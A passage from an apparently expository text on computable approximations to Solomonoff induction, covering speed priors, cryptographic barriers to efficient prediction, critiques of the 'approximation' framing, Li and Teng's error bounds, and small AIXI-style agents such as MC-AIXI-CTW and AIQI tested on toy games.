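The time penalty weakens the regret bound slightly. If a 100-bit program generates the readings and takes n² steps to print n of them, then S_Kt gives the first n readings a probability of at least 2^(−100) / n². Its total log loss is at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits, or 140 bits after a million readings, compared with 100 bits for M. Each wrong guess about the next bit adds at least one bit to the loss, so the robot makes at most 140 errors in the first million readings. This bound keeps rising slowly with n, whereas M's errors stop at a fixed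 number.

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | At most of order log n | At most of order log n |
| Extra loss when the source involves chance | No useful bound known | At most of order √(n log n) |
| Time to calculate, any record of n readings | Exponential in n | Doubly exponential in n |
| Time to calculate when some program prints the sequence in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |

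"Polynomial" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The second row covers sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. A program that reproduces a noisy record has to contain the noise, and because S_Fast counts length twice, it penalizes each noise bit twice. For the faulty switch, the best available bound allows an extra loss of 0.29 bits on every reading forever. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast really is worse on such sources, but have not proved it.

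S_Kt predicts better than S_Fast but takes much longer to compute. A computer can calculate either prior by running programs in order of their Kt score and adding up the weights until the remaining weight is negligible. For S_Fast, the weight remaining after score k is at most 2^(−k), so a score of about 2n is enough for n readings, which takes roughly 2^(2n) steps. For S_Kt, the bound on the remaining weight shrinks only like 2/(k + 1), because a vast number of long, fast programs might still contribute. The calculation has to continue to a score of about 2^n, and each further unit of the score doubles the work. For fifty readings, or half a second of data, S_Fast would need about 2^100 steps, which would take 40 million years on the machine above, and S_Kt would need more steps than Lloyd estimates the universe has performed.

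S_Fast's advantage in the last row of the table is smaller than it looks, because the polynomial's constant includes a factor of 4 for every bit of the program that generates the sequence. For a 50-bit program, S_Fast again needs about 2^100 steps.

Filan and colleagues prove that neither prior can be computed in polynomial time on every record. They use Putnam's construction, which takes a predictor and builds a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. A fast program for either prior would make that sequence fast to generate. But both priors provably learn sequences that can be generated quickly, so no such program exists.

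A predictor can run in polynomial time if its designer picks the polynomial in advance. Filan and colleagues describe a method, published by Vladimir Vovk in 1989, that limits a model's program length to a number of bits proportional to log n for a record of length n. The number of programs to consider then grows only polynomially. After a million readings log₂ n is only about 20, so the class of programs grows very slowly. A model that needs even slightly more time than the chosen polynomial is never included.

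### A source that defeats every fast predictor

Putnam constructs a separate sequence to defeat each predictor, and generating that sequence takes at least as long as running the predictor. Cryptography provides sources that take little computation to run, and a single one would defeat all fast predictors.

A one-way function is easy to calculate and hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is quick, for example, but nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby showed that any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time program can distinguish from coin flips.

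Suppose the robot's readings come from a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, whose output no efficient test can tell from coin flips. A predictor that guessed noticeably more than half of the readings correctly would be such a test, since nothing can guess more than half of coin flips correctly on average. So no efficient predictor beats chance by more than a negligible amount, and over the first million readings it loses about a million bits. If the generator's code takes 1,000 bits and the seed 256, Solomonoff's predictor M loses only about 1,256 bits in total, up to a constant. Finding the seed by trying every possibility would take about 10^77 runs, far too many for an efficient predictor.

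Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although practical cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, no efficient predictor can succeed on all efficiently generated data, so no robot can be proved universal in this sense. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Encrypted messages that reach the robot's radio are an example of data that efficient predictors fail on, but the robot has little reason to predict them. The walls and floors it has to deal with may be much easier to predict.

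### Prediction without one-way functions

Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, claim that one-way functions are the only obstacle to universal extrapolation, which "is possible precisely when cryptography is not". They state this result without a full proof.

The predictor uses a time-bounded version of the universal prior M. Q(x) is the probability that the universal machine, given random input, prints something that begins with x within t steps. Like M, Q has a dominance property, which covers every source that a program can generate within the time limit.

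Forecasting with Q is hard, even though drawing samples from it is easy, because the robot has to find tapes that match its record and see what they print next, and random tapes almost never match a long record. Impagliazzo and Levin turn this into a problem of inverting a function. If a fraction 2^(−k) of all tapes print something that starts with x, then a random collection of about 2^k tapes probably contains one of them, and a string of about k bits is enough to pick it out. The length of the shortest string that picks out a matching tape is therefore an estimate of −log₂ Q(x). To find that string, a computer has to work back from an output to an input, which it can usually do efficiently if one-way functions do not exist. The robot then calculates its forecast from the estimates for x and for x followed by a 1.

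Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, wrote out the first full proof. They also calculated that, for a source that takes d bits to describe, about d / (ε²δ) observations are enough for the forecasts to be within ε of the true probabilities at all but a fraction δ of positions. With d = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is a million readings times an unknown constant. At a hundred readings a second, a million readings take about three hours.

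These guarantees hold on average, for sources that an efficient process has picked at random. The exceptions are sources with high computational depth, meaning that a short program can print their description but takes very long to do so. The predictor's running time at least doubles with each bit of depth. Efficient processes rarely produce deep strings; the probability of a depth above k bits is roughly t · 2^(−k).

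The 2025 paper by Hirahara and Nanashima removes the exceptions but needs a stronger assumption. If an efficient program can estimate the length of the shortest fast program for any string, one polynomial-time predictor works for every efficient source. The proof has two versions. With the same 1,000-bit source and tolerances, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first again needs about a million readings, but the exponent of its running time grows as the tolerance for failure shrinks. The second avoids this growth but needs about 10^14 readings, which would take the robot 32,000 years to collect.

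All of this is possible only if encryption does not work, because an engineer with such a predictor could also break the codes that protect the robot's software updates.

### What efficient programs can do without such assumptions

Hirahara and Nanashima's 2025 paper also contains a predictor that needs no unproven assumption. It splits the record into short blocks and gives the candidate programs all the finished blocks as input, so they have to reproduce only the current block. If nine bits of that block have arrived, random programs match them about once in 512 tries, up to a constant factor. The predictor tries random programs until one matches, then uses that program's next bit as its prediction.

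Hirahara and Nanashima's predictor works on exactly those sources whose data an efficient program can compress well, one block at a time, given all the earlier data. They prove that these are also the only sources that any efficient program can predict one bit at a time to a fixed accuracy. So whenever an efficient program can predict a source, their predictor can too, given some polynomial time allowance. They do not say how a designer would find the right allowance for an unfamiliar source, and they concede that the constant from the universal machine may make the method too slow to use. The predictor also fails on pseudorandom data, as every other efficient predictor does.

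In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) avoid the cryptographic barrier by having the learner predict only a label for each input in a stream from an unknown process. A robot might predict from each camera image whether the floor ahead is safe. It never has to predict the next image, so the process that generates the images may even be pseudorandom. The correct labels must follow a fixed rule from a known class with finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "safe if the measured distance is above some threshold" make up a class of dimension 1.

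Under these conditions, one algorithm learns the labels for every process that a program can simulate within a given polynomial time, and its error rate falls towards zero. It trains on random samples from a time-bounded universal prior like Q, so it never has to find tapes that match a record. Its running time is polynomial in the number of rounds, but the exponent grows with the VC dimension. The algorithm also needs a procedure that, given any set of labelled examples, finds a rule in the class to fit them. If the class does not contain the true rule, learning from such samples can be impossible even when the VC dimension is 1.

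The error rate falls very slowly. For T rounds and N simulated samples, the bound on the number of errors includes the term

D · T / log₂(1 + N/T),

where D is the KL divergence between the real process and the universal prior, at most roughly the length of the program that generates the inputs. Take D as 100 bits and ignore the constant in front. To push this term below one error in ten rounds, the logarithm has to reach 1,000, and the learner needs about 2^1000 samples per round. Voitovych and colleagues prove that no algorithm restricted to such samples can improve much on this trade-off in general.

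## What counts as an approximation and how much it loses

Designers usually describe truncated mixtures and speed priors as approximations to Solomonoff induction. In engineering, an approximation normally comes with an error figure. For example, 3.14 differs from π by less than 0.002. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* calls a quantity "estimable" if a program can calculate it to any requested precision. π is estimable, but Solomonoff's forecasts are only limit-computable, so they come with no reliable error figure. A robot's predictor can therefore be called an approximation only in a weaker sense.

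### The gold standard view

Solomonoff did not regard incomputability as a practical problem. In a 2009 abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he wrote that the incomputability of algorithmic probability, his name for the universal prior, "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". In 1997 he had called algorithmic probability a kind of "gold standard" for induction systems, and Hutter describes AIXI the same way for artificial intelligence. On this view, designers should limit program length and running time to what their hardware allows, then raise the limits as hardware improves. If the limits rose without bound, the forecasts would approach M's. Sterkenburg compares this idea with ideal epistemology, a branch of philosophy that seeks norms of reasoning people could approach but never fully satisfy.

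Supporters also compare approximating Solomonoff induction to playing chess. A program that followed every line of play to the end would play perfectly. No computer can do this, but programs that look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the rest have beaten world champions. The comparison is imperfect because the rules of chess set one standard of perfect play, whereas Solomonoff induction has a different ideal predictor for each universal machine.

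### Why any computable predictor qualifies

Sterkenburg argues that every computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, because the choice of universal machine is free. For any such predictor, there is a universal machine on which a length-limited version of Solomonoff induction is exactly that predictor.

Suppose a machine runs Laplace's rule of succession, which never learns the pattern 010101..., whenever its program starts with a 0. If the program starts with a 1 and then a thousand 0s, the machine runs the remaining bits as a program for an ordinary universal machine. This machine is universal because it can still run every program. But if programs are limited to 1,000 bits, Laplace's rule is the only model that produces any output, so the truncated mixture follows that rule.

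Sterkenburg concludes that describing machine learning as progress towards Solomonoff induction explains nothing, since any collection of methods would fit the description. He allows that the ideal may have motivated some researchers, but he doubts that it should guide them. It doesn't specify which universal machine to aim for or which of two computable methods is better. He thinks the advice to pursue it amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible. Adding "and prefer the simple ones" doesn't help, because every predictor favours data that are simple by some measure of description length. He would rather designers ask what assumptions their method makes and whether those suit the data.

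### Neth's dilemma

Every computable predictor also loses the ability to learn all computable patterns, because Putnam's diagonal argument applies to it. Sterkenburg points out that, as a further consequence, two computable approximations need not converge on each other. The philosopher Sven Neth turned this into a dilemma for supporters of Solomonoff induction in 2023. They answer the objection that its forecasts depend on the universal machine by saying that the forecasts of different versions converge as data accumulate. They answer the objection that nobody can compute the forecasts by saying that a robot can use a computable approximation. Neth argues that they cannot give both replies, because the convergence in the first need not hold for the approximations in the second.

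Versions of the ideal predictor converge because each dominates the others, so they assign probability zero to the same outcomes. Computable predictors may differ on this, because each assigns probability zero to some infinite computable sequence that another may give positive probability.

For example, suppose robot A uses Laplace's rule and robot B uses an equal mixture of Laplace's rule and "repeat 01". If the bump sensor alternates forever, B soon becomes almost certain of each next reading, while A's forecasts stay close to one half. They disagree even more about the distant future, because A always gives probability zero to the sensor alternating forever, while B's probability for this starts at one half and approaches 1.

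Supporters could accept only approximations that agree about which sequences have probability zero. These would converge, but they would all rule out the same computable sequences in advance, and Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid such assumptions. Supporters could also say that M gives the robot's real beliefs and the approximation is only used to report them. Neth doubts that a physical system can hold incomputable beliefs. For a robot, it is hard to see what the claim would mean, because the approximation alone determines everything the robot stores and does.

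### What defenders can still claim

Defenders' best answer is to give up universality and rely on the regret bound, which holds for any countable class of models. If two robots' classes both contain the true source, their forecasts converge to the true probabilities and so to each other. Robots A and B disagree forever only because A's class does not contain "repeat 01".

A designer can sometimes make one class contain another. Suppose a second machine can run the first machine's programs using an interpreter c bits long. A mixture on the second machine with a length limit of L + c then includes every program of up to L bits on the first, if it also allows for the interpreter's slowdown. This takes about 2^c times as much computation. For c = 10 the factor is about a thousand, which may be feasible, but for c = 100 it is about 10^30.

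This answers Neth for sources within the shared limits, but Sterkenburg is still right that the designer's choice of class matters. His objection about the word "approximation" is weaker once the designer has fixed a machine, because we can then measure how far a predictor is from the ideal. If "repeat 01" has a weight of 1/64 on the chosen machine, the mixture gives the first 100 alternating readings a probability of at least 1/64, whereas Laplace's rule gives them about 2^(−103). This string alone makes the KL divergence between the two at least about 1.5 bits, and over 1,000 readings it is more than 15 bits, so Laplace's rule is clearly a poor approximation on this machine.

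### A small distance from the ideal

A small KL divergence is useful only if it also means good forecasts. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, a preprint from October 2026, Li and Teng prove the extent to which it does. They say they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, and checked and revised the proofs themselves.

Li and Teng call the sources that might generate the data "environments". Their ideal predictor ξ is a mixture that gives each environment μ a prior weight w(μ). In the universal case, the class includes every source that a program can sample from without ever stopping, and the weights are proportional to 2^(−K(μ)). A predictor ρ is within η of the ideal if its expected log loss exceeds that of ξ by at most η bits on streams sampled from the mixture. This excess is the KL divergence between ξ and ρ. Training a neural network to minimise its log loss on such streams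 also minimises η.

η is a total over the whole stream. If a predictor loses a thousandth of a bit more than the ideal on each reading, its η is 1,000 after a million readings.

Li and Teng measure forecasts by squared error, summed over both possible outcomes and all steps. When the next bit is certain, a forecast of one half adds 1/2 to the total, and a fully confident wrong forecast adds 2.

Their first result concerns the average over environments, with each counted according to its prior weight:

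average excess error of ρ over ξ ≤ (ln 2) · η.

The proof uses the fact that, after any record, the forecast of ξ is the average of the environments' forecasts, weighted by how probable each environment is given that record. The mean squared distance from a set of values to any point equals their variance plus the squared distance from that point to their mean. Replacing ξ with ρ therefore increases the mean squared distance to the environments' forecasts by exactly the squared gap between the forecasts of ξ and ρ. Over all steps, these squared gaps add up to at most (ln 2) · η.

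The result also holds for KL divergence, without the factor ln 2, but fails for squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. Li and Teng give an example in which the stream is all 1s with weight 3/4 and all 0s with weight 1/4. The mixture's first forecast for a 1 is 3/4, but a forecast of 9/10 has the lowest average Hellinger error. Lowering the forecast slightly below 3/4 therefore raises the average error by far more than a multiple of η.

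In any single environment, the guarantee is much weaker:

total error of ρ in μ ≤ 1.10 · ( log₂(1/w(μ)) + η/w(μ) ),

where 1.10 is the rounded value of e · ln 2 / (e − 1). Under a universal prior, the term η/w(μ) is of order η · 2^K(μ), so it doubles with every bit of the environment's complexity.

With η = 0.01 and an environment of weight 2^(−20), or about one in a million, the figures are as follows.

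| Quantity | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Excess of ρ over ξ, averaged over all environments | At most 0.007 |
| Error of the exact mixture ξ in this environment | At most 14 |
| Error of ρ in this environment | At most about 11,500 |

An error of 14 is equivalent to predicting 28 readings by coin toss, or about a quarter of a second of data at a hundred readings a second. An error of 11,500 is equivalent to predicting 23,000 readings that way, or nearly four minutes of data.

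### How a predictor can hide its errors

Li and Teng construct a predictor that makes errors of size η/w, which shows that this term is unavoidable. They start with a deterministic environment and pick an opening stretch of its output, y, to which the mixture assigns a very low probability, q. The new predictor copies ξ everywhere except after y. If the readings begin with y and continue as this environment would, the predictor assigns probability one half to each of the next N readings.

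Each of these forecasts adds at most 1 bit of log loss, and only on streams that begin with y, which have probability q. The N changes therefore add at most q · N bits to the KL divergence, so the predictor can make N = η/q of them without adding more than η bits. But y always occurs in the chosen environment, so the predictor makes all N bad forecasts.

If nearly all of the mixture's probability for y comes from an environment of weight 2^(−20), then q is also about 2^(−20). With η = 0.01, the predictor can make 10,485 useless forecasts in a row, with a total squared error of about 5,242. Multiplying that error by the environment's weight adds 0.005 to the average, within the limit of 0.007. An engineer who tested the robot on 10,000 streams sampled from the mixture would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one that begins with y.

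The same η would also allow confident errors, such as about 1,570 readings in a row on which the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of only 1 per cent. This is one reason the result matters for malign behaviour in trained networks.

For the universal prior, Li and Teng also have to show that environments with suitable openings exist. They consider strings made of m ones, then a zero, then any m bits. There are 2^m such strings for each m, so at least one has complexity of at least m bits. None of the strings, for any m, is the beginning of another, so their probabilities under the universal prior add up to at most 1. It follows that each string's probability is at most a constant times 2^(−K), where K is the string's complexity. An environment that prints one of the complex strings and then zeros forever has about the same complexity as the string, so q is within a constant factor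 of the environment's weight. There are infinitely many such environments.

The construction proves that a predictor close to the ideal can fail this badly in a rare environment, but not that predictors produced by ordinary training do.

### Limits of the guarantee for a real robot

No computable predictor has a finite η over an unlimited stream. By Li and Teng's theorem, a predictor that did would have finite total error in every computable environment, so it would learn every computable pattern. Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor can do this. The theorems can therefore apply to a robot only for a fixed number of readings.

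Putnam's argument alone does not imply that η is large over that period. If the sequence that defeats the predictor has a weight of 2^(−1000), Li and Teng's inequality requires η to grow by only about 2^(−1000) bits per reading in the long run. Most of a real robot's η will probably come from simpler patterns that it predicts badly.

An η of 0.01 is also a very strict requirement. With the η of 1,000 from the earlier example, the average excess is at most 693 over a million readings, which is still a useful guarantee. But the largest possible error over those readings is two million. Even Li and Teng's tightest bound exceeds this for any environment with a weight below about 1 in 2,900, so the theorem guarantees nothing for those environments.

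A robot's designers also have to train on a finite sample, in which some possible streams never appear. A predictor fitted to the sample may give one of these streams a probability of zero, which makes η infinite. Li and Teng avoid this by measuring the distance from the ideal in squared error. They prove that the part of the expected error due to the limited sample shrinks exponentially as the number of training streams grows, but the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the least likely stream. For one second of readings, or 100 bits, that probability is at most 2^(−100), so the bound becomes useful only after at least 2^199 training streams. Real training may need far fewer, although they don't prove this.

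### Changing the mix of environments

A robot may meet environments in different proportions from those in its training. Li and Teng prove a theorem for the case in which no environment becomes more than C times as probable as before. The average excess error is then at most

(ln 2) · ( √(log₂ C) + √(C · η) )².

The comparison here is with the ideal mixture for the new proportions. When C = 1, the formula gives the average-case result. If the robot meets only one environment, C is 1/w and the result is a single-environment bound of the same order as the first one. With η = 0.01, this bound is tighter than the first when w = 2^(−20), at 7,917 compared with about 11,500, but looser when w = 1/1,024, at 28 compared with 22. The bound for a family of environments that made up a fraction 1/C of the prior falls between the average-case and single-environment results. With η = 0.01, the bounds are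 as follows.

| Family's share of the prior | Bound on average excess error |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.007 |
| 1/32 | 5.4 |
| 1/1,024 | 28 |
| 1/32,768 | 335 |
| 1/1,048,576 | 7,917 |

Engineers can improve the guarantee for a rare family by training on it more often, provided they know in advance that the family matters. Suppose staircases make up about a millionth of a robot's training streams, as in the last row. If engineers raise this share to 1 per cent and again reach η = 0.01, the bound for staircases falls from 7,917 to about 9. The bound for the original mix of streams rises only from 0.007 to 0.034.

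Li and Teng also suggest a method that does not require this knowledge. Training can minimise the square, or a higher power, of a stream's log loss, so that rare but large losses count for more. Squaring replaces the term η/w in the bound with its square root, but adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of readings. η then measures the excess in squared loss, so 0.01 is no longer the same target.

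The theorem also covers a change of universal machine. If switching machines changes program lengths by at most c bits, an environment's weight can change by a factor of up to 4^c. The change in length accounts for a factor of 2^c, and rescaling each set of weights to add up to 1 can contribute another 2^c. The bound on the average excess is then of order c + 4^c · η.

Changing machines adds at most c bits to the exact predictor's regret bound, but the loss it adds for an approximate predictor can grow exponentially with c. When c = 10, C is 4^10, or 2^20, so a predictor within 0.01 bits of the ideal on one machine is only guaranteed to have an average excess below 7,917 under the other machine's weights. When c = 100, η would have to be about 10^(−60) to keep the second term near 1. A hundred bits is less than 13 characters of text, and most practical interpreters are much longer, so the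 theorem guarantees little if a robot's designers build an approximation around the wrong machine.

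## Experiments with small-scale versions of the ideal agent

A computer that runs programs one at a time can consider only very short ones. Researchers who wanted a working version of the ideal agent have therefore mostly replaced general programs with a class of models that a computer can average in a single calculation. The best-known result is MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that learned several small games from experience alone. It predicts with context tree weighting (CTW), an algorithm that Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, and picks actions by simulating possible futures.

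### Context tree weighting

CTW predicts each bit from the bits just before it, called its context. A context tree sorts contexts into groups. The smallest tree has one group, so it ignores the context. A tree that splits once has two groups, one for contexts that end in 0 and one for contexts that end in 1. Further splits use earlier bits.

Within each group, CTW counts the 0s and 1s and forecasts with the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimator. After a 0s and b 1s, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is

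(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1).

Laplace's rule adds 1 to each count, whereas the KT estimator adds 1/2.

If the depth limit is one bit, only these two trees exist. Suppose the bump sensor reads 01010101 and the reading before that was a 1, so that the first 0 also has a context.

| Tree | Counts | Probability of the eight readings |
|---|---|---|
| No context | Four 0s and four 1s | (1/2 · 3/2 · 5/2 · 7/2)² / 8! ≈ 0.0011 |
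| One bit of context | After a 1, four 0s; after a 0, four 1s | (1/2 · 3/4 · 5/6 · 7/8)² ≈ 0.075 |
| Equal mixture of the two | | About 0.038 |

Coin tosses would give these eight readings a probability of 1/256, or about 0.004. After the eight readings, the tree with one bit of context holds 98.6 per cent of the weight. It assigns a 90 per cent chance to the next reading being 0, the other tree assigns 50 per cent, and the mixture assigns 89 per cent.

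Deeper trees use the same step repeatedly. Every node n stands for one context and stores a weighted probability for the bits that followed it:

P(n) = ½ · KT(n) + ½ · P(n0) · P(n1).

The first term covers the tree that stops splitting at n. The second covers all the trees that split further, where n0 and n1 are the contexts one bit longer than n. Multiplying the two sums pairs every term in one with every term in the other, so a single multiplication accounts for every pair of subtrees. At the maximum depth, P(n) is the KT probability.

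There are 5 trees of depth at most 2, and 458,330 of depth at most 5. For depth at most 20, the number of trees has more than 185,000 digits. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf, so CTW updates the exact average over all these trees in time proportional to the depth. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), which uses CTW with a depth of 20 to score text, describes the calculation for each bit as a weighting across 21 levels.

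The mixture favours small trees because it gives each tree a weight of 2 to the power of minus its code length, which is the number of nodes minus the number of leaves at the maximum depth. By dominance, the mixture's log loss exceeds that of any tree by at most that tree's code length. Learning the probabilities inside each group adds about half of log₂ n bits per group after n readings. On the alternating sensor, the depth-one mixture therefore loses about 22 bits over a million readings, and its loss keeps growing slowly, whereas the ideal predictor's loss would stop growing.

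### From prediction to action

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, extended CTW to an agent that chooses actions. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, all encoded as bits. It adds the action's bits to the context but does not predict them. It keeps a separate context tree for each bit of the observation and reward, so a bit encoding a wall never shares counts with a bit encoding a score. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) described an earlier version and claimed it was the first practical agent built from the theory of AIXI.

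The ideal agent would then calculate the expected reward of every action by working through every possible future. This is impossible even in a small game. With four actions, two possible responses and twelve steps of lookahead, there are 8^12 futures, or about 69 billion. MC-AIXI-CTW samples a few hundred or a few thousand instead, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. One simulation works as follows:

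1. Starting from the present, the agent follows the tree of futures it has already sampled. CTW supplies the observations and rewards.
2. When it reaches a future it has not sampled before, it adds it to the tree.
3. It continues with random actions up to the lookahead limit.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average at every point it passed through.

In step 1, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

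estimated reward (scaled to between 0 and 1) + C · √( ln T / Tₐ ),

where T is the number of simulations that have reached this point, Tₐ is the number that then tried action a, and C is a constant. After 100 simulations, an action tried 50 times gets a bonus of 0.30 C, and one tried 4 times gets 1.07 C. The agent therefore spends most of its simulations on promising actions without abandoning the others.

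In theory, a Bayesian planner needs no separate instruction to explore, because it gathers information whenever doing so raises its expected reward. A planner that looks only 2 to 12 steps ahead misses most of that benefit, so Veness and colleagues made the agent act at random part of the time while it learned. In one maze, the agent was still choosing 78 per cent of its actions at random after 2,500 cycles, though its model was by then good enough for near-optimal play.

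### Scores on small games

The researchers tested the agent on nine simulated games. Most of them hide information, and some have noisy observations.

- In the 1d maze, the agent moves left or right among four cells and every observation is the same.
- In the cheese maze, a mouse sees only the walls around it, and several cells look alike.
- In Tiger, the agent pays 1 to listen for a tiger behind one of two doors, and hears correctly 85 per cent of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10, and opening the other costs 100. In the extended version, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and has to stand before opening a door.
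- In the 4×4 grid, the agent looks for a rewarding corner without seeing where it is.
- It plays tic-tac-toe against random moves, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it.
- Kuhn poker uses three cards, and the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy.
- Pacman is the arcade game with only local information about walls, food and ghosts.

The table shows what the agent needed to reach optimal or near-optimal play on the first eight. The scores are averages over 5,000 cycles without random exploration, run on a workstation with two quad-core 2.53 GHz processors.

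| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Reward per cycle | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | |
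| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Veness and colleagues give 1/18 as the best possible score for Kuhn poker. The other figures in the last column follow from the rules, assuming the doors in Tiger are reshuffled after each opening. The agent's score in Tiger is slightly above the long-run maximum because a few lucky door choices can shift an average over 5,000 cycles.

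The researchers compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other learning algorithms. U-Tree, from 1996, divides histories into states when a statistical test shows that they lead to different rewards. Active-LZ, published in 2010, predicts with a method taken from file compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every game tested. Active-LZ learned more slowly, and U-Tree's tests were too slow for long runs. No reference version of U-Tree was available, so the researchers wrote and tuned their own, which makes that comparison somewhat less certain. These results predate the success of deep neural networks at video games, so they are weak evidence of how the agent would rank today.

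Veness and colleagues also tested the CTW model with a simpler planner in place of the tree search. This planner tries each first action and then moves at random. It scored about the same on most games, but did worse at rock-paper-scissors, where it scored 0.20, and much worse at Extended Tiger, where it scored −0.97. Both games reward planning ahead. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper. They suggest that in the other games, learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

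Pacman is far larger, with about 10^60 underlying states, and nobody knows the best possible score. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it kept improving with more experience and more simulations. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

### What the context trees leave out

Rathmanner and Hutter call CTW an efficient approximation of Solomonoff induction. It keeps the mixture, the preference for simple models and the regret bound, but replaces programs with tables of what tends to follow each short context. These tables are laws of finite span, the kind Carnap wanted to restrict induction to, and the tree's depth limits their span.

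If a sensor reads 1 on every 200th reading and 0 otherwise, a short program can predict each 1 by counting to 200. A context tree of depth 32 uses only the last 32 readings to make its prediction. Whenever those are all 0s, the probability it gives to a 1 settles at about 1/168, even when the 1 is due.

The depth limit is measured in bits, not moves, so it is tighter than it looks. In the Pacman tests, the depth was 96 bits and each cycle took 26 bits, so the agent's forecasts depended on fewer than four moves of history. This may be why it behaved erratically in long corridors. A 32-by-32 black-and-white image takes 1,024 bits, so a depth of 96 would cover less than a tenth of it. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

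Raising the depth takes little extra computing time but does not solve the problem, because a large tree has many groups, and the agent has to see each group many times before that group's counts are informative.

### Better contexts and changing worlds

Veness and colleagues proposed replacing the most recent bits with yes-or-no questions about the whole history. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng built an agent that does this in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022). They write the questions in a formal logic, so a question can refer to events long ago or to a relationship between objects. For the 200-reading sensor, the question "was the last 1 exactly 199 readings ago?" would be enough.

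A large set of questions makes the mixture too slow, so the agent first discards those that do not help to predict reward. For each level of reward, it checks which questions help identify when that reward is unusually likely. It repeats the check on random subsets of the questions and keeps the questions that often pass. CTW then averages over the trees that the remaining questions can form. Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent by having it control simulated epidemics in large contact networks, a richer problem than any of the 2009 games.

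The designers still have to supply the questions in advance. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) describes an agent that a person can give new knowledge while it is running. The agent uses this knowledge to build new candidate models, and its performance is guaranteed relative to the best sequence of models available to it. In further tests, including epidemic control, the agent adapted quickly to useful new knowledge.

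Ordinary CTW also gives old data as much weight as new data. If a group contains 10,000 0s, it needs 10,000 1s before its forecast probability of a 1 reaches one half. At a hundred readings a second, a robot whose bump sensor failed could spend 100 seconds relearning the forecast for that one group.

*Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2025) handles abrupt changes by using the CTW prior to average over ways of dividing time into segments. It tests this on bandits, which are sets of slot machines with unknown odds. With two machines and four segments of constant odds over about a million plays, the bound on extra log loss is about 1,400 bits, or 0.0013 bits per play. Computation time per play grows logarithmically with the number of plays. A bandit has no hidden state to track and needs no planning, so the result covers only part of what a robot would need.

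### Agents that do not simulate the future

Tree search takes most of MC-AIXI-CTW's computing time. Compress and Control, a 2015 method that Veness and other researchers tried on Atari video games, avoids the search by predicting total future reward with a compression model. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) note that the theory behind Compress and Control covers only games in which the agent can see the whole state. Their agent, AIQI, also predicts future reward directly, and they prove that it eventually becomes nearly optimal in a much wider class of environments. The proof assumes that the agent's class of predictors includes the true predictor, which itself depends on how the agent behaves.

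Kim and Lee built a small version of the ideal agent using context tree weighting (CTW) and tested it on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs of each. On the grid, the agent predicts the reward over the next 12 steps, rounded to one of 13 levels, and usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Given the same computing time, it earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW on all three games.

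The result shows that AIQI needs less computation than MC-AIXI-CTW, but not that it eventually plays better. To save time, Kim and Lee gave MC-AIXI-CTW at most 200 simulations per move and stopped it after 10,000 cycles. In the original experiments, it needed five million cycles to master Kuhn poker. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with far more computation.

AIQI also has a weakness when it learns from someone else's behaviour. For example, a task might pay 1 if the robot performs every step correctly, nothing if it starts the task and slips, and a small amount if it does something else. If the training data come from an operator who nearly always slips, AIQI learns that starting the task is worth little, and avoids it. An agent with a model of the environment could work out what would happen if it performed every step correctly. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can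 fail permanently in such a case.

### Searching for actual programs

Jürgen Schmidhuber's OOPS, the *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, keeps general programs as its hypotheses. It extends Levin search by letting new programs reuse code that solved earlier problems, which can greatly shrink the search. With 70 instructions to choose from, there are about 3 × 10^18 programs of ten instructions. If earlier solutions supply five of those instructions, only about 1.7 billion possibilities remain for the other five.

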